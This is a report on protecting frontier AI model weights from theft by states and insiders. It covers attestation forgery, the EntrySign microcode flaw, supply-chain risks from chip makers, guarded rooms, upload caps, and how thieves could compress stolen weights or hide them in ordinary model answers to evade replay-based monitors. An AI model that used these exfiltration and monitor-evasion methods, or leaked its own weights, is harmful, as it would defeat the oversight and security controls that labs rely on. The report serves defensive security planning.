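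An integrity tree adds a lot of overhead for a model with a trillion weights but would add little for a KMS that handles a few keys. Until a server processor offers one again, a laboratory could keep its master key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that banks use for the same purpose. This would stop an interposer from reading the master key, but the module could still release a model's data key in response to a forged report.

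### Sensors that erase keys

A tamper sensor detects when someone opens or cuts into a case, and a tamper response erases the secrets before the intruder reaches them. Thiergart and colleagues list this erasure as one possible response for accelerators at SL5.

Erasing a server's secrets can be very fast. The CPU's memory is already encrypted, so destroying a small key makes a terabyte unreadable. The HBM has no such key on an H100, and the GPU has to overwrite the weights or lose power:

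$$t_{\text{wipe}} = \frac{\text{memory size}}{\text{write speed}} \approx \frac{80\ \text{GB}}{3{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 27\ \text{milliseconds}$$

This assumes the GPU still responds. Cutting the power is a useful backup, although memory chips can keep some data for a short time afterwards, particularly when cold.

To detect the installation of an interposer, a sensor has to work while the server is off. An attacker generally has to shut the server down before removing a memory module, and by then the weights are gone from memory. The weights are at risk when the server restarts with the interposer in place and requests the key from the KMS again. A sensor with its own battery could record that the server was opened and make the KMS withhold the key until someone has inspected the machine. Even without a sensor, the KMS should treat every unplanned shutdown as possible tampering.

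Tamper sensors would stop most hurried attempts by a technician to install an interposer. They offer less protection against someone who knows how to disable them, and none against an interposer installed before they were switched on. They also cause false alarms, because memory modules in a large data centre fail regularly and every repair triggers the sensors as an attack would. Operators who get used to resetting the sensors will eventually do so after a real attack.

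### Inspection and shielding

The SL5 draft calls for inspecting critical hardware before first use and at intervals afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. A careful look inside the case should reveal a separate board between a memory module and its slot. Finding a circuit built into a modified module would probably require an X-ray and a known good module for comparison. Software is unlikely to detect DDRop, because the attack runs at normal speed and lets the attacker restore the original data.

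Inspection works best before a server receives the key. If inspectors come every 30 days and an attacker installs an interposer at a random time, it will have been there for 15 days on average when they find it, whereas the attack may take minutes. The laboratory can still learn from a later inspection that it should replace its keys, but it cannot recover weights that have already been stolen.

The draft also requires shielded rack enclosures, built to an NSA specification, for systems that handle the most sensitive models. Shielding blocks radio emissions, and separate power conditioning hides the pattern of electricity use from anyone monitoring the supply line. Both protect against the power and electromagnetic measurements discussed earlier if the attacker takes them from outside the rack. Neither stops an interposer, which is already inside the rack, though shielding could cut off a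 hidden device that transmits by radio. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided whether racks need the full NSA specification or a weaker one.

### Guarded rooms under ICD 705

The SL5 draft bases its buildings on Intelligence Community Directive 705, or ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. It calls the protected areas Red Zones and adapts the rules as follows:

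- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows.
- Everyone enters through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits only authorised people.
- Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.
- Vendors and other visitors have a constant escort, who logs what they do.
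- Motion detectors cover the room. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is accessible, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers.
- Network cables that carry traffic from the weights out of the zone run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even when the traffic is encrypted.

These rules would stop an outsider from walking in and make it difficult for one bribed technician to work unobserved. They are the main defence against every attack in the table, because each attack normally begins with someone touching the server.

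An alarm may not prevent tampering, because someone could install DDRop in the few minutes before the guards arrive. The guards would catch the intruder but might not find the device. After an alarm, the laboratory should therefore treat every server in the room as suspect and withhold its keys from them until they are inspected.

The draft leaves two important weaknesses unresolved. First, it questions whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and a two-person rule fails if a state recruits both people. Second, it lets the laboratory's own chief security officer certify the building, whereas a government body accredits a real intelligence facility. The draft questions whether self-certification provides any meaningful assurance, and it may not if the laboratory is under commercial pressure to open a data centre on time.

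### Tying attestation to known machines

A guarded room protects only the machines inside it, so the KMS must be able to identify those machines. Chuang and colleagues report that, in response to their attack, some operators of TEE services began to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. Others are introducing lists of individual processors that may receive secrets, which the researchers describe as more restrictive. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

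Keeping a list of processors forces the attacker to tamper with one of the laboratory's own machines and costs little compared with a new building. A laboratory that rents servers would need the provider to commit to particular chips and report every replacement.

The list should cover GPUs as well as CPUs and record which ones belong together. TEE.fail used a GPU report borrowed from another computer, which a KMS would have rejected if it had checked the pairing. But an attacker who had forged the CPU's report could still pass on a fresh report from the correct GPU if that GPU was in the same compromised server. Once someone has tampered with a listed machine, every identity in it can be genuine even though the software is not, and the KMS cannot detect this from the reports alone.

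## Deciding how far to trust chip makers and suppliers

A list of approved processors helps only if the processors are what their manufacturer says they are. In theory, TEE users have to trust only the processor's manufacturer, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. That is a much shorter list than a cloud provider's entire staff. But a state that robs, infiltrates or compels the manufacturer may be able to defeat the protection on every machine that company has sold, and the laboratory could still receive valid attestation reports.

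### What a chip maker holds

| What the maker holds | Normal use | What a state could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity keys, and the authority that certifies them | Prove that a chip is genuine | Make an ordinary computer pass as a protected chip |
| Firmware signing keys | Prove that firmware comes from the maker | Install firmware that turns off the isolation |
| Revocation and reference-value services | Tell verifiers which chips and firmware to accept | Get a stolen key or malicious firmware accepted |
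| Debug access | Diagnose faulty chips | Read protected memory |
| The unpublished design | Build the product | Search it for flaws, or add one |

An attacker who copied device identity keys on NVIDIA's production line could impersonate the GPUs those keys belong to, and one who stole the signing key of NVIDIA's certificate authority could certify GPUs that do not exist. Checking GPU identities against a laboratory's inventory would expose the invented GPUs but not the impersonated ones, because their identities match GPUs the laboratory owns.

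A state may also be able to extract root keys from a finished chip. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted an Intel SGX root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer processor. The key protects other secrets fused into the chip, so Intel cannot fix the problem with an update. Nobody has demonstrated the same attack on a current server processor.

Losing AMD's firmware signing key would be more dangerous than losing NVIDIA's. Either key would let an attacker get malicious firmware past the check at start-up, leaving attestation as the next defence. An NVIDIA GPU should still report a different measurement for the altered firmware. But AMD's attestation key depends on the firmware's version number, so malicious firmware with a valid signature and the same version number could sign reports that look genuine.

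An attacker who controlled NVIDIA's reference-value service and could sign its files could add the measurement of malicious firmware to the accepted list. The laboratory can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the list and reviewing each addition, but that does not help if NVIDIA itself ships the malicious version as a routine update. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, is independent of the cloud provider. Unmitigated Risk favours this separation because otherwise the provider may be checking its own machines. But the separation offers little protection if Intel is compromised, because Intel also makes the processors.

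Chip makers keep debug access to find out why returned chips failed. They lock it on the chips they sell, but anyone who can issue the unlocking credential can look inside a running chip. The debugging flaw that AMD disclosed in February 2026 shows that debug access can be a security risk even if nobody steals that credential.

An attacker working inside a vendor could change the product's design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of someone manipulating the vendor's source code. A planted flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake, and the attacker knows about it from the day the product goes on sale.

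A government with authority over a chip maker may not need to steal anything, because it could order the company to help. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign special software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to sign the code. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A laboratory therefore has to consider which governments can give orders to its chip maker and that company's suppliers.

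### EntrySign: forging AMD's microcode

AMD's processors are supposed to accept only microcode updates that AMD has signed. EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), a flaw that Google researchers disclosed in 2025, let attackers get around this check without stealing AMD's signing key.

To check a signature, the processor first reduces the update to a short fingerprint. AMD used a function called CMAC for this, which processes the data block by block. Leaving out a special step for the last block:

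$$c_i = E_K(c_{i-1} \oplus m_i)$$

Here *m* is a block of the update, *E* is AES encryption with key *K*, and the last *c* is the fingerprint. CMAC is meant for two parties who share a secret key and want to detect changes by outsiders. Anyone who knows *K* can calculate a correction that gives a different update the same fingerprint. A proper hash function has no secret key and does not allow this.

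Every AMD processor needs the same *K* to check updates, so extracting it from one chip compromises all the others that use it. The researchers had an easier task because the key was already public. According to Google's explanation, quoted by the security researcher Solar Designer (2025) in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, an old Zen 1 chip used an example key printed in a NIST publication, and AMD reused that key until at least Zen 4.

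The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, and SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand attackers with that access. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and acknowledged that malicious microcode could compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of a CVM. As a demonstration, the researchers made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. They also marked the result as invalid so that correctly written software would reject it, but an attacker could omit that precaution.

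AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updated the Secure Processor so the new check is in place before the main cores can load microcode. On SEV-SNP machines, the attestation report shows whether the server has the fix, and a KMS can withhold keys from any server that lacks it.

Getting the fix onto servers took longer. Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, AMD sent customers a fix on December 17, and the two companies disclosed the flaw publicly on February 3, 2025. News of it had partly leaked in January. According to Solar Designer, the motherboard maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a download page that month and removed the mention within about a day of a Google researcher drawing attention to it. Google published its tools on March 5. AMD did not list Zen 5 as affected until April 7, and it planned to release a fix for its Zen 5 server chips that month.

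More than a year later, some machines still needed fixing. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the makers of a widely used version of Linux, explains that an operating system update cannot fully fix the flaw. The operator needs new boot firmware from the motherboard's manufacturer. Without it, a server cannot load microcode newer than AMD's release of October 27, 2025. The microcode fix for Skyfall dates from August 2026, so a server without that firmware probably cannot load the fix through the operating system.

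### The theft from NVIDIA in 2022

NVIDIA discovered an intrusion into its network on February 23, 2022. A criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data and began publishing it. The first 20 GB included two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*.

NVIDIA used these certificates to sign Windows drivers and programs. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* describes how criminals used them to make malware look like genuine NVIDIA software. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. Newer versions of Windows 10 running with Secure Boot required a stricter type of certificate, which limited the damage, as *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*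 explains.

The stolen certificates could not be used to sign GPU firmware or attestation reports. Those depend on different keys, and there is no public evidence that the thieves obtained them. GPU confidential computing also did not reach customers until 2023. The theft therefore gives no reason to reject an H100's attestation report.

The rest of the stolen data matters more for a laboratory today. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reports that the published files included source code for data-centre GPU drivers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer*, the group also claimed to have schematics, firmware data and "everything about Falcon", the small control processor that NVIDIA used inside its GPUs. The H100's security processors use a newer design, but NVIDIA announced the H100 only a month after the break-in, so documents about it were presumably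 on the company's network at the time. An intelligence service would have kept the theft quiet, but this criminal group made it public because it wanted money.

### From the design to the loading dock

| Stage | Who is involved | What an attacker could do | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip maker and suppliers of design tools and ready-made circuits | Plant a flaw | Documented for encryption machines |
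| Fabrication | A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan for NVIDIA and AMD | Add or alter circuits, or copy keys | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Packaging | Packaging plants and memory makers | Add or replace a part inside the package | No known case |
| Board and server assembly | Contract manufacturers and makers of smaller chips | Add a chip or change firmware | One famous case, disputed |
| Shipping | Freight companies, warehouses and customs | Open the box and modify the contents | Documented for network equipment |

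A laboratory that buys a GPU therefore relies on many companies it has no contract with. For example, Gu and colleagues note that the separate chip that checks firmware on some NVIDIA boards comes from another company, Microchip.

The best evidence for tampering during shipping is an internal NSA document from 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden, that describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing surveillance implants and sending it on. The clearest case of tampering by a manufacturer is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and sold rigged machines to governments for decades. In 2024, Israel supplied Hezbollah with thousands of pagers with explosives built in, which shows that a state can also control the production of an entire batch of hardware.

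In 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The story is weak evidence that the attack happened, though such an attack is technically feasible.

A backdoor added at the foundry remains hypothetical for commercial processors, but University of Michigan researchers showed in 2016 that one could work. They built a chip with a tiny extra circuit that gave a program full control after the program repeated an unusual pattern of operations. Ordinary testing would almost never produce that pattern. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor built in during manufacture could bypass every other security mechanism in the chip.

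Shipping and assembly look like better targets than the foundry for a state that wants to steal model weights. Changing a chip's design takes months, may damage the chip, and puts the backdoor into products all over the world, where someone may find it. Modifying a few servers on their way to a known customer is quicker and leaves less evidence.

### China's questions to NVIDIA

Governments suspect chip makers too. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU the company sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator feared someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and demanded an explanation with supporting documents. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security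 risks with its H20 chip* reports that the regulator itself cited one such proposal, the Chip Security Act.

NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). A few days later, it also denied building in "kill switches" (Sun, 2025, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips*). None of these reports describes any technical evidence of a backdoor, but outsiders cannot confirm NVIDIA's denials because most of the chips' design is closed.

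Bill Foster, a US congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says NVIDIA told him privately that it could meet the bill's location requirements. The industry association that NVIDIA belongs to had earlier called such rules "potentially infeasible". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises Foster's interview with *MIT Technology Review*. NVIDIA did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

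On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs would have to prove where the hardware is (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). They have to use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, and *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that NVIDIA will send inspectors. The company is also creating three senior posts for compliance, security and intelligence (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

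This shows that a chip maker can impose new monitoring under political pressure. It does not support China's accusation, because reporting a GPU's location is very different from reading its memory. A laboratory that rents GPUs from one of these companies should find out what the software reports and keep that software out of the CVM. NVIDIA's inspectors should also have an escort, like any other visitor to a room that holds weights.

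### Checking what the makers say

Outsiders could test some of these claims if chip designs were open. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022 as an open-source root of trust, the part of a chip that starts first, holds its identity and measures its firmware. OpenTitan, which Google launched in 2019, does a similar job and can also be a separate chip. Anyone can read these designs. If a public specification had shown CMAC being used as a hash function, a cryptographer would probably have objected years before EntrySign.

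Caliptra also gives the chip's owner some control. Its design allows for a second firmware signature from the owner, so that the maker's key alone is not enough to authorize firmware. The owner can also mix random data into the chip's identity after delivery, so that a secret copied at the factory is not enough to reproduce that identity. But Caliptra covers only a small part of an accelerator. The rest can remain closed, and a published design does not prove that the foundry followed it.

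An outside audit can cover more of the product if the maker cooperates. Google reviewed TDX and found serious flaws, which Intel then fixed, and Amazon had the security company NCC Group check its claim that staff cannot access Nitro servers. Gu and colleagues studied the H100 without such help and could not determine which of its processors sets up confidential mode, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents identify different ones. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on GPUs could make access to source code a condition of purchase. For SL5, RAND also recommends that the laboratory employ its own experts to look for unknown flaws.

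X-rays can reveal tampering such as an extra chip on a board or a changed connection in a package, but not a few altered transistors among billions. An electron microscope may reveal those. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, compared microscope images of four chips with their design files and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, whose 28-nanometre process is far behind those used for AI accelerators. The method also destroys the chip and requires the maker's design files.

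Inspecting a sample has a further limit. If *k* of *N* devices are tampered with and the laboratory inspects *n* at random with a perfect test, its chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

| Devices tampered with, out of 10,000 | Chance of finding one by inspecting 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 64% |
| All | 100% |

Sampling therefore helps against a backdoor in every chip but does little against a state that modifies a single server. One modified server may be enough to steal the weights, because the whole model passes through the CPU when it loads. The laboratory can make such targeting harder by buying through ordinary channels, not revealing which units will hold weights, and choosing those units at random after delivery. It should also inspect every server that will run the KMS, since there are only a few.

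The SL5 draft adds rules for dealing with suppliers:

- The laboratory keeps an inventory of its direct suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are, and assesses them continuously.
- Contracts pass the security requirements down to subcontractors, and the laboratory also looks into their suppliers.
- Outside developers of critical components go through the laboratory's own vetting system.
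- The laboratory buys from lists of qualified manufacturers.
- It agrees on security features with chip makers before they finalise a design, because nobody can add them to finished silicon.

The last rule is probably the most valuable, although it will not produce a better chip for several years. Most of the others refer to a general NIST guide and contain little about AI hardware. They also depend on bargaining power that a laboratory may not have. A laboratory can demand vetted staff from a small supplier, but TSMC is unlikely to share personnel records with a customer's customer. The US Trusted Foundry program vets chip factories, but private companies can use it only if they work for the government.

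### Why a second supplier protects a cable but not a GPU

For network connections between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other. The first encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result:

$$C = E_2(E_1(P))$$

If the manufacturer of the outer device has planted a backdoor, the device can leak only ciphertext from the inner one. The inner device handles plaintext, but everything it sends passes through the outer device, which scrambles any message hidden in the data. A backdoored inner device could still signal slowly through the timing of its traffic. Apart from this timing channel, an attacker has to compromise both manufacturers. If each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The risks may not be independent if both manufacturers buy the same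 chip from the same factory.

A GPU has to multiply by the weights, so it needs them unencrypted. Putting another company's GPU before or after it would not hide the weights from it. Running copies of the model on two makers' GPUs would increase the risk, because an attacker could then steal the weights by compromising either company. If each company independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, the risk would rise from 5% to 9.75%.

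A lab could run half the model's layers on one maker's GPUs and half on the other's, so that neither maker's chips held all the weights. An attacker who compromised one maker's chips would still get half a frontier model and might be able to retrain the rest. Cryptographic methods can split each weight between two chips so that neither share reveals it, but they are far too slow for a large model.

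A second supplier helps more with the equipment around the GPU. The KMS and the program that checks attestation reports can run on another company's processor, and the network equipment can come from other companies. An attacker who can read the weights through a backdoored GPU still has to get them out of the building, and a device from an unrelated manufacturer can limit how much data leaves.

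## Limiting what authorised code can send out

A limit on outgoing data is useful even if every chip is what its maker says it is. A TEE keeps other software away from the weights, but the program inside has to read them to run the model. That program could also send them out, even if memory encryption, attestation and key release all work perfectly.

### Leaks in approved code

An ordinary bug in authorised code may be enough to leak the weights. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that became public in 2014, let anyone on the internet fetch up to 64 KB of a server's memory per request, because the code did not check a length that the requester supplied. Attackers reportedly used it for months before it became public (RAND, 2024). An enclave program with a similar bug would still have the expected measurement, so the KMS would send it the key.

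Someone can also plant a leak in authorised code. In 2024, an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. The contributor who added it had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Reproducible builds catch code that someone adds during the build, but not a leak in source code that reviewers have approved.

An insider could sign bad code without knowing whom it helps. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone, including a campaign group whose cause the employee supports. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that employees needed a second person's approval to access its weights, and that changes to sensitive code needed cryptographic signatures. Its security standard at the time did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

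The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected models, at least one with the highest internal clearance. Both still have to understand what they approve. Anthropic used its model Claude to help review routine code changes, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to mislead an AI reviewer. The SL5 draft also limits the software in a weight enclave to a minimum, so people have less code to check by hand.

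### Checking combinations of operations

Careful review of each piece of code doesn't prevent composition attacks, in which a hostile host combines harmless operations into a harmful sequence. A simplified example shows how little has to change:

| Step | Approved sequence | Composition attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decrypt the user's request into area A | Same |
| 2 | Multiply A by the weights and store the result in area B | Skipped |
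| 3 | Copy area B to the output area | Copy the weights to the output area |
| 4 | Encrypt the output area and send it | Same |

Every operation in the right-hand column has a valid signature. One defence in the SL5 draft is a list of approved sequences of operations that the accelerator's firmware enforces. The list has to include memory addresses as well as the order of operations, because step 3 uses the same copying operation in both columns.

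Thiergart and colleagues consider Huawei's Ascend-CC a promising example of this approach. However, serving software makes many decisions while it runs, such as which requests to process together and how to split a long prompt. A strict list would therefore slow or break the service, while a loose one might let an attack through.

The other defence is to merge small operations into a few large verified programs called fused kernels, which greatly reduces the number of possible sequences. Fifty separate operations allow 50⁵, or about 312 million, sequences of five steps, while four fused kernels allow 4⁵, or 1,024. Each sequence can still run on different inputs.

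In the extreme case, a single fused kernel would take in an encrypted request and return only the next token. If the model chooses from 200,000 tokens, each run could release at most 18 bits. A laboratory can build fused kernels without the chip maker's help, but it may have to rewrite and verify them for each new model or chip.

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether either defence is practical for real workloads. Answering users' requests is probably the easiest case, because the model repeats much the same steps for every token. Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, is harder because researchers need to read the values that a fused kernel would hide.

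### Copies outside the protected servers

These checks don't protect other copies of the weights. RAND warns that attackers can still steal the weights if a less secure copy exists, however good the security is elsewhere.

Such copies can accumulate in many places at a frontier laboratory. During training, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model used to restart after a failure. A run that saves one every six hours for three months produces about 360, and any of the last few dozen would be worth stealing. Backups may preserve checkpoints that the laboratory thought it had deleted. Engineers also make smaller versions for faster serving, and researchers load the weights into tools for testing and fine-tuning.

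RAND's SL2 allows untracked copies of the weights on the internal network if the laboratory applies the same rules to all of them. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

RAND observes that most people who use the weights do not need to read them freely. A researcher who only wants the model's answers can send it prompts through a restricted interface. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights themselves. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered reducing access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

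### Protecting weights from the start of training

The most complete solution is never to let the weights exist outside protected hardware. That would place several demands on a training cluster:

- Every server passes attestation before it receives any part of the model, including servers that replace failed ones in the middle of a run.
- The hardware encrypts the traffic between chips and between servers.
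- The training program encrypts each checkpoint before saving it, and the KMS releases the key only to approved programs.
- Error logs and crash reports contain no weights.
- Fine-tuning, testing and interpretability research take place under the same protection.

Training would also run more slowly, but researchers' lost time could matter more. Researchers often work in interactive coding environments, where they run a few lines, look at the result and change the next few. The SL5 draft bans these environments inside weight enclaves. All code has to pass testing and be signed before it runs there, so a small correction that now takes minutes could take hours or days.

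Experiments that do not need the protected weights can run elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments with looser rules. Researchers could try out ideas on small models there and bring only finished code into the enclave. This would help less with problems that appear only at full scale.

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would reduce productivity. A laboratory racing its competitors is unlikely to accept such measures for all its research, but it could apply them to its largest training run and everything derived from it.

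### A hardware cap on outgoing traffic

The SL5 draft assumes some of these defences will fail, so it requires hardware at the edge of each weight enclave that limits how fast data can leave. The limit should hold even if an attacker controls every server inside and nobody has noticed.

Greenblatt (2024), in *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, gives the reasoning. Most secrets are small, but a frontier model's weights fill an enormous file. A device that only counts and delays outgoing data can also be very simple, which makes it easier to check than a modern processor. For a model of *M* bytes and a limit of *B* bits per second,

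$$t = \frac{8M}{c\,B}$$

Here *t* is the time needed to send the whole model, and *c* is how many times smaller the thief can make it. For a trillion one-byte weights, or one terabyte:

| Outbound limit | Uncompressed | 7 times smaller | 80 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
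| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 3.6 years | 116 days |

An attacker could send the uncompressed weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second link before a security team could respond. With a cap of one megabit per second, the same transfer would take three months, which gives the team time to notice, and by the end of it the laboratory may be close to releasing a better model. The cap has to apply to the combined output of all the enclaves that hold the model, because an attacker who controls ten of them could otherwise send a different tenth of the weights from each.

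Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a specific limit. They suggest ways to stay within a tight limit, such as removing the model's private reasoning from its answers and summarising results before sending them out. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted drives.

That rule makes it hard to train one model across several sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that copies of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would have to exchange 1.34 terabytes of corrections after every training step. A step might take ten seconds, but each exchange would take 30 hours at 100 megabits per second. The draft mentions daily exchanges by physical drive as a speculative alternative.

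Anthropic had preliminary limits on outbound data in place by May 2025. It said setting them up had forced it to learn how data left its systems, which also helped it detect attacks. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, so they were evidently still too high for that. RAND's experts were sharply divided on such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

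### How compression weakens the cap

The compressed columns in the table come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies compress models to make them run faster, which limits how much detail they can discard. A thief can discard more and repair the damage later with extra training.

The researchers divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list, so they had to store only the list and each match's position in it. They then repeated the process on the remaining errors. This reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but a model that already uses one byte per weight would shrink about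 sevenfold.

A larger model, with 7 billion weights at about 1.5 bits each, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although the researchers used only a twentieth as much repair training. The 80-fold column, which assumes 0.1 bits per weight, is more speculative. A 70-billion-weight model still closely matched its original numbers at that level, but the researchers did not fully test its abilities. A laboratory should plan for at least sevenfold compression and treat 80-fold as possible.

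Compressing the weights on the laboratory's own servers takes computing time that somebody might notice. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to resist compression, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10%. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. It can only help trace a theft after it has happened.

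### Small models and busy services

The cap also gives smaller models less protection. A model with 100 billion one-byte weights would take only nine days to send at one megabit per second, even uncompressed. Small models also usually produce more text, so they need a higher limit. Greenblatt later became less optimistic about upload limits because companies had begun to favour smaller models.

The cap must also leave room for the answers that customers pay for. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 produce up to 1.4 megabytes of text per second, assuming two bytes per token. At that rate, the system would send out a terabyte of text in about eight days. A cap of one megabit per second would limit it to less than a tenth of its full output.

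Greenblatt suggests compressing the answers. The laboratory would place identical copies of a weaker model inside and outside the enclave. Both copies would predict the same next token, so the enclave would need to send data only where the stronger model's token differs from the prediction. The weaker model must be one whose theft the laboratory could accept.

In a small experiment, this reduced the text to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the 72-GPU system would just fit under a cap of one megabit per second, but a hundred such systems would need 72 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte in 31 hours. Images would raise the requirement further, since under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, one image a day increases a typical user's traffic about fiftyfold.

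A tight cap is therefore realistic for internal research or a small group of users, but not for a service with millions of customers. The SL5 draft assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls where it is not.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

An attacker who has to share a connection with real traffic can hide the weights in that traffic, a technique called steganography. A language model often assigns nearly equal probabilities to two possible next words. A compromised server could choose between them according to the next bit of the stolen weights, and the answer would still read normally.

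*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying requests on a separate, trusted server. Language models choose words using random numbers, which are generated from a starting value called a seed. If both servers use the same seed, they should choose nearly the same words. Rounding differences between machines cause a few innocent mismatches, and the attacker has to hide the stolen data among those. The researchers estimate that this raises the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. Compressing the weights sevenfold would reduce that to about a month.

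Replaying works against a compromised server, but not necessarily against bad code that the laboratory has approved. If both servers run the same program with a planted leak, their answers may match. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

Very slow leaks are also hard to detect. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combined evidence from many answers while keeping the risk of any false alarm below 1%. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the method raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could change words only where the choice was nearly tied. On one model, the method failed to detect the resulting leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers.

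At that rate, the 72-GPU system would need almost 12 years to leak a terabyte, but it could leak a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens, the length of a few long answers.

### What fits under any cap

A cap on outgoing data can be useless if an attacker has already copied the encrypted weights from ordinary cloud storage. The attacker then needs only the 32-byte data key from the enclave, which a one-megabit-per-second connection can send in less than a millisecond. A laboratory that relies on a cap should also keep the encrypted weights behind it.

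The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, or an intruder from using the model where it is. Greenblatt thinks using the model this way is probably much less serious than stealing the weights, but could still cause huge problems.

An attacker can also copy a model by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about two gigabytes, or 0.2% of the size of the weights, and would pass through a one-megabit-per-second cap in less than five hours. Brown and colleagues report that such copies usually perform much worse than the original, but the studies they cite are from 2023 and 2024 and are limited evidence of what a state could do with today's models. A public service has to look for suspicious customers and limit what each can collect. On an SL5 network with no outside connections,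 a thief would first have to get the answers out of the building.

The algorithms behind a model are smaller still. Thiergart said that an important secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that these ideas exist in documents and in researchers' heads, and can leak through a casual conversation. They report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, a state that learned two years' worth of a laboratory's methods could match its results with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

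Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. Thiergart thinks the extreme form common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

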